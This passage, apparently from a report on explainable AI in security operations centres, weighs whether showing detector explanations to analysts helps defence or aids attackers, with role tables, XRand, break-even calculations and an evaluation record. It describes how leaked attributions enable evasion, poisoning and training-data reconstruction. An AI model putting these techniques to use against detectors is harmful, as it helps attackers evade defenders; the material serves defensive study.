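| Threat hunter | Find the same pattern elsewhere | Main features in order, related alerts, and scores on request | Moderate: more detail, but few readers |
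| Model engineer (the maintainer) | Find and fix the detector's errors | Everything, including baselines and counterfactuals | Little added, since this person already has the detector |
| Customer whose network the SOC monitors | Respond to an incident | What happened, which accounts and files it affected, and what to do | High: the SOC can't control who reads it |
| Blocked end user | Regain access | A notice that the system blocked the login, and a help-desk number | Very high: the reader may be the attacker |

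If blocked users are not shown the reason, the honest employees among them have to phone the help desk, which needs a reliable way to check who is calling.

The maintainer may work for another company. Nadeem and colleagues point out that a model's users and designers are often in different departments or organisations, and found six papers that mixed up the two roles. A SOC that buys its detector may have to send the vendor full attributions, along with information about its own staff.

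Auditors may also want explanations to check whether a detector meets legal requirements. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) considers this use questionable because of the limitations of explanation methods. An auditor would learn more from the test results than from SHAP charts.

An explanation can also reveal the record it describes. In the linear version of the VPN detector, each failed login adds 0.03. Anyone who knows that weight can work out from an attribution of +0.42 that there were 14 failed logins, even if the company has deleted the record. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes experiments in which attackers reconstructed people's data from Shapley values, including values from commercial services. The company should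 therefore protect stored explanations at least as carefully as the logs.

### What the protections cost

| Protection | Cost to the user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role | Analysts have to request extra detail | Mostly proposals |
| Evidence instead of feature weights | Less insight into why the detector fired | Analysts like and use it, but its value to attackers is untested |
| Coarser or altered explanations | Harder to see how close the decision was, or which features mattered | Tests on some attacks, with mixed results |
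| Delayed explanations | No help during triage | Official advice to slow access, but no test |
| Query limits | Maintainers may have to wait | Partial or indirect |
| Logging | Less privacy for analysts | Official advice, but no test |

CORTEX, the design by Rastogi and colleagues, includes access by role, but they didn't test whether it keeps explanations from attackers. The NCSC recommends making the most secure setting the only option where possible, and the default otherwise. The restriction also has to cover tickets, e-mails and exported reports, because otherwise a threat hunter can paste the full attribution into a ticket that every Tier 1 analyst can open. In a two-person SOC where both people do everything, a separate account for maintenance work may be more realistic than separate roles.

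Showing evidence instead of feature weights fits what analysts ask for, and users of the university SOC companion kept most of its screenshots. An attacker who reads that an address has a bad reputation can switch to another, but could often have looked up the reputation without the explanation. The travel calendar is more sensitive because it shows when an unusual login would seem normal.

#### Rounding, noise and altered rankings

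Rounding the numbers in an explanation makes it harder to calculate a detector's weights. If the VPN explanation says "mainly the failed logins" instead of +0.41, an attacker can't tell how much each login adds. But the attacker still learns to reduce the number of failed logins, which may be enough to evade detection.

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRand*, tried to protect the ranking itself. They considered a cloud service that labels files and returns a SHAP explanation with each label. An attacker adds up many explanations to rank the features that suggest harmless software, then uses the top ones in a poisoning attack like Severi and colleagues'. XRand randomly swaps some of the top $k$ features in this overall ranking with features from the next $\tau$ places. Each top feature stays where it is with probability

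$$p=\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+\tau-1}$$

where $\beta$ depends on a privacy setting, $\varepsilon$. A lower $\varepsilon$ means more swaps. XRand favours the swaps that do the least damage to the explanations, then adjusts each one to fit the new ranking while keeping it as close as possible to the detector's behaviour.

With 1% of the training data poisoned and $\varepsilon=1$, the attack's success rate fell from 77.8% to 10.2% for a detector made of decision trees. Nguyen and colleagues report that the explanations remained about as faithful as before, but their test could easily miss damage to them. It removed the top 20% of features, or about 470 of 2,351, while XRand moved features only within the first 60 places. If the ten protected features share the privacy setting equally, the formula gives each at most about a 2% chance of keeping its place. An analyst who reads only the top five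 could therefore see quite different features. The swaps affect features that indicate harmless software, so explanations of malware may change less. No analysts took part in the experiment.

Tests of other alterations gave mixed results. According to Oksuz and colleagues, one set of measures, including noise, reduced attackers' ability to identify training records by 46.5–95% and made explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Another alteration changed the accuracy of an attacker's copy of a model by less than one percentage point. Both experiments used images, so a SOC cannot rely on their figures. If a service adds fresh noise to each explanation, an attacker can request the same explanation 100 times and average the answers, which cuts independent noise to a tenth. XRand avoids this by randomising the ranking only once.

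A defence that protects one output can leave another exposed. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that disguised a model's confidence scores but not its explanations, and attackers could still use the explanations to identify training records fairly well. The SOC therefore has to test all the outputs a recipient sees in combination, including the score of 0.94 beside the chart.

#### Limits and logs

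Query limits slow down an attacker who needs thousands of explanations, but they do little against one who needs only a few or can spread requests over several accounts. They also don't stop anyone from reading a stolen report.

Logging access to explanations can reveal a leak, though it doesn't prevent one. If an analyst's account suddenly opens 400 old explanations at 3 a.m., the SOC can lock the account and start replacing the detector. The NCSC recommends recording suspicious queries and reviewing the records regularly, which takes staff time.

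None of these protections stops an attacker who explains a surrogate model instead, unless the restrictions also make it harder to build the surrogate.

### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a year, 100 attacks on a company raise alerts. Analysts miss 20 of these attacks without explanations and 15 with explanations, so the explanations prevent five misses.

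If the explanations leak, 20 of the 100 attacks evade the detector. Analysts would have missed three of those 20 anyway (15%), so the leak adds 17 misses. With a leak probability of $q$, the expected number of misses is $15+17q$. This equals the original 20 when

$$q=\frac{5}{17}\approx0.29$$

So the explanations reduce the expected number of misses only if the chance of a leak is below about 29%.

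More generally, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the shares of attacks that analysts miss without and with explanations, and let $e$ be the added evasion after a leak. If no attacks evade the detector without a leak, the break-even probability is

$$q^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{e(1-m_1)}$$

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Misses without explanations | With explanations, no leak | With explanations, after a leak | Break-even leak probability |
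|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 20 | 15 | 32 | 29% |
| Explanations increase overreliance | 20 | 23 | 38.4 | None: explanations always do harm |
| Surrogate lets 12 attacks evade anyway | 29.6 | 25.2 | 32 | 65% |
| Surrogate lets 20 attacks evade anyway | 36 | 32 | 32 | None: explanations always help |
| Coarser explanations | 20 | 16 | 22.7 | 60% |

The overreliance row is based on an IDS that also recommends whether to close or escalate each alert, and wrongly recommends closing 20 of the 100 attacks. Without explanations, analysts miss ten of these 20 and ten of the other 80, for a total of 20. With explanations, they miss only five of the other 80. In the basic example, they still miss ten of the 20, for a total of 15. But if the explanations make the wrong recommendations more convincing, analysts might miss 18 of the 20, for a total of 23. The company would then be better off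 without explanations, even if they could never leak.

An increase from 10 to 15 misses among those 20 attacks, or 25 percentage points, would cancel the benefit. In Bono's trial, verdicts and reasons together increased misses among wrongly cleared attacks by 29 points. The reasons may have caused little of that increase, but an effect this large is plausible enough for the company to test for it.

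In the fourth row, an attacker can evade the detector as well with a surrogate as with leaked explanations. Twenty attacks get through whether or not the explanations leak, and analysts handle the remaining 80 better with explanations. Hiding the explanations would cause four more misses without protecting the company. In the third row, a leak still helps the attacker, but less than in the basic example.

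The coarser version prevents only four misses, but it also lets only eight attacks evade detection after a leak. Its expected result is better than the full version's when the chance of a leak is above about 10%, and worse below that.

The basic example is pessimistic because it assumes that a leak helps attackers for the whole year. If the company noticed the leak and replaced the detector within three months, the leak would add about four misses instead of 17. The explanations would then be slightly worthwhile even if a leak like this happened every year. Noticing leaks and retraining the detector faster may therefore help more than further restricting what analysts can see, provided the new detector doesn't have the same weakness.

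The benefit of five fewer misses is the hardest number to measure. A study would need about 900 independent decisions on real attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 15%, and more if each analyst made several of them. Suppose a smaller study finds that explanations prevent five misses, with an interval from two extra misses to 12 fewer. The company shouldn't show explanations at all if they cause two extra misses, but it could accept a leak probability of up to 65% if they prevent 12. The calculation can't settle the question with data like that, but it shows that measuring the benefit better matters more than settling whether the leak probability is 10% or 15%.

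The calculation also leaves out reading time. At 15 seconds each, explanations for the example network's 1,099 daily alerts would take about four and a half hours to read.

### Using explanations without showing them to analysts

Senevirathna, Sandeepa and colleagues, in *Enhancing Accountability, Resilience, and Privacy of Intelligent Networks with XAI* (2025), propose that developers use explanations to weigh a model's performance against accountability, resistance to attack and privacy. They applied it to four uses:

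| Use | What they found |
|---|---|
| Classifying encrypted traffic | Neural networks performed best, but a model made of decision trees offered a better balance overall |
| Detecting malware | Using fewer features cost less than 0.7% of performance and improved resistance to evasion by 10–80% |
| Federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data | Strong privacy protection reduced performance by up to 70% on images of digits, but SHAP and a plotting method still helped to reveal participants who had poisoned the training |
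| Emergency calls in healthcare | A neural network that reads heart recordings was 96.2% accurate, and LRP explained it more consistently than SHAP |

The malware result is the most useful one for a SOC, because it suggests that accepting a small loss of performance can increase resistance to evasion. But the range of 10–80% is too wide for a company to predict how much it would gain. These results concern models and explanations, not human decisions, so they can't be used to judge whether an analyst would handle alerts better.

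Explanations can also go to software rather than people. In *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Almufarreh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), preset rules use SHAP and LIME explanations to adjust a detector's threshold and alerts. The researchers call this XAI2, for "explainability as intervention". For example, when explanations showed that the detector was flagging harmless connections because they carried a lot of data, the rules changed the threshold for such traffic. The false-alarm rate on the UNSW-NB15 dataset fell from 18% to 6%.

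The study's "analysts" were those preset rules, so it measured no human decisions. Almufarreh and colleagues planned to compare three conditions: no explanations, explanations that nobody acts on, and explanations that change the alerts. However, they report only an overall before-and-after result. They also didn't compare that result with ordinary threshold tuning or check how many more attacks the detector missed afterwards. Raising the threshold nearly always reduces false alarms, even without explanations, so the fall to 6% is weak evidence for the value of SHAP or LIME.

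The starting figure of 18% is also doubtful. The detector's reported precision (94.8%) and recall (96.1%) imply a false-alarm rate of about 3% if 35% of the test records are attacks, as in the study's dataset, or about 5% if half are. The 18% may apply only to the three kinds of unusual traffic the study lists separately. Even a rate of 6% would produce about 60,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

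### A one-page evaluation record

The company should write down its decision so that someone who wasn't involved can check it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that studies of explanation-based attacks state how the attacker gets the explanation, what the same attacker can do without it, and which attack routes a defence leaves open. A SOC should record the same details alongside the results from analysts. Failures and untested assumptions should have their own rows so that a reader can tell whether a test went well or was never run.

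The record below is for the coarser version of the VPN explanation, and its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Tier 1 sees the relevant log entries and the three main features in order, without scores. Threat hunters can request scores. Maintainers see everything. Customers get an incident summary, and blocked users get a help-desk number. |
| System tested | VPN detector, version 4, with TreeSHAP. The baseline is the company's average session. |
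| Faithfulness | Passed on 300 alerts. Removing the top five features lowered the score 4.2 times as much as removing five random ones for true alerts, and 3.6 times as much for false alerts. |
| Effect on analysts | They missed 20% of attacks with the verdict alone and 16% with the explanation. The 95% interval runs from 10 points fewer to 2 points more, so there may be no benefit. |
| Overreliance | Analysts followed wrong advice to close an alert in 48% of cases without explanations and 52% with them. The study was too small to rule out a rise of 15 points. |
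| Effect on attackers | Added evasion was 8 points, with the same knowledge and 20 queries in both conditions. The testers edited records and didn't send live traffic. |
| Break-even | A leak probability of 60% a year. The team's own estimate is 15%, which is a guess. |
| Failures | Written rationales still blamed a guessed password after a tester swapped the scores, so the company doesn't show them. Analysts objected to 31 of 120 altered explanations and 26 of 120 correct ones, so they can't be relied on to spot manipulation. |
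| Untested assumptions | Outsiders can't build a good surrogate. Night-shift analysts react like the day-shift volunteers. The benefit lasts beyond the first month. |
| Routes still open | The vendor's support staff can see full attributions, and old tickets still contain scores. |
| Owner and next review | The head of the SOC. Repeat the tests after any retraining, change of recipients or suspected leak, and in any case within six months. |
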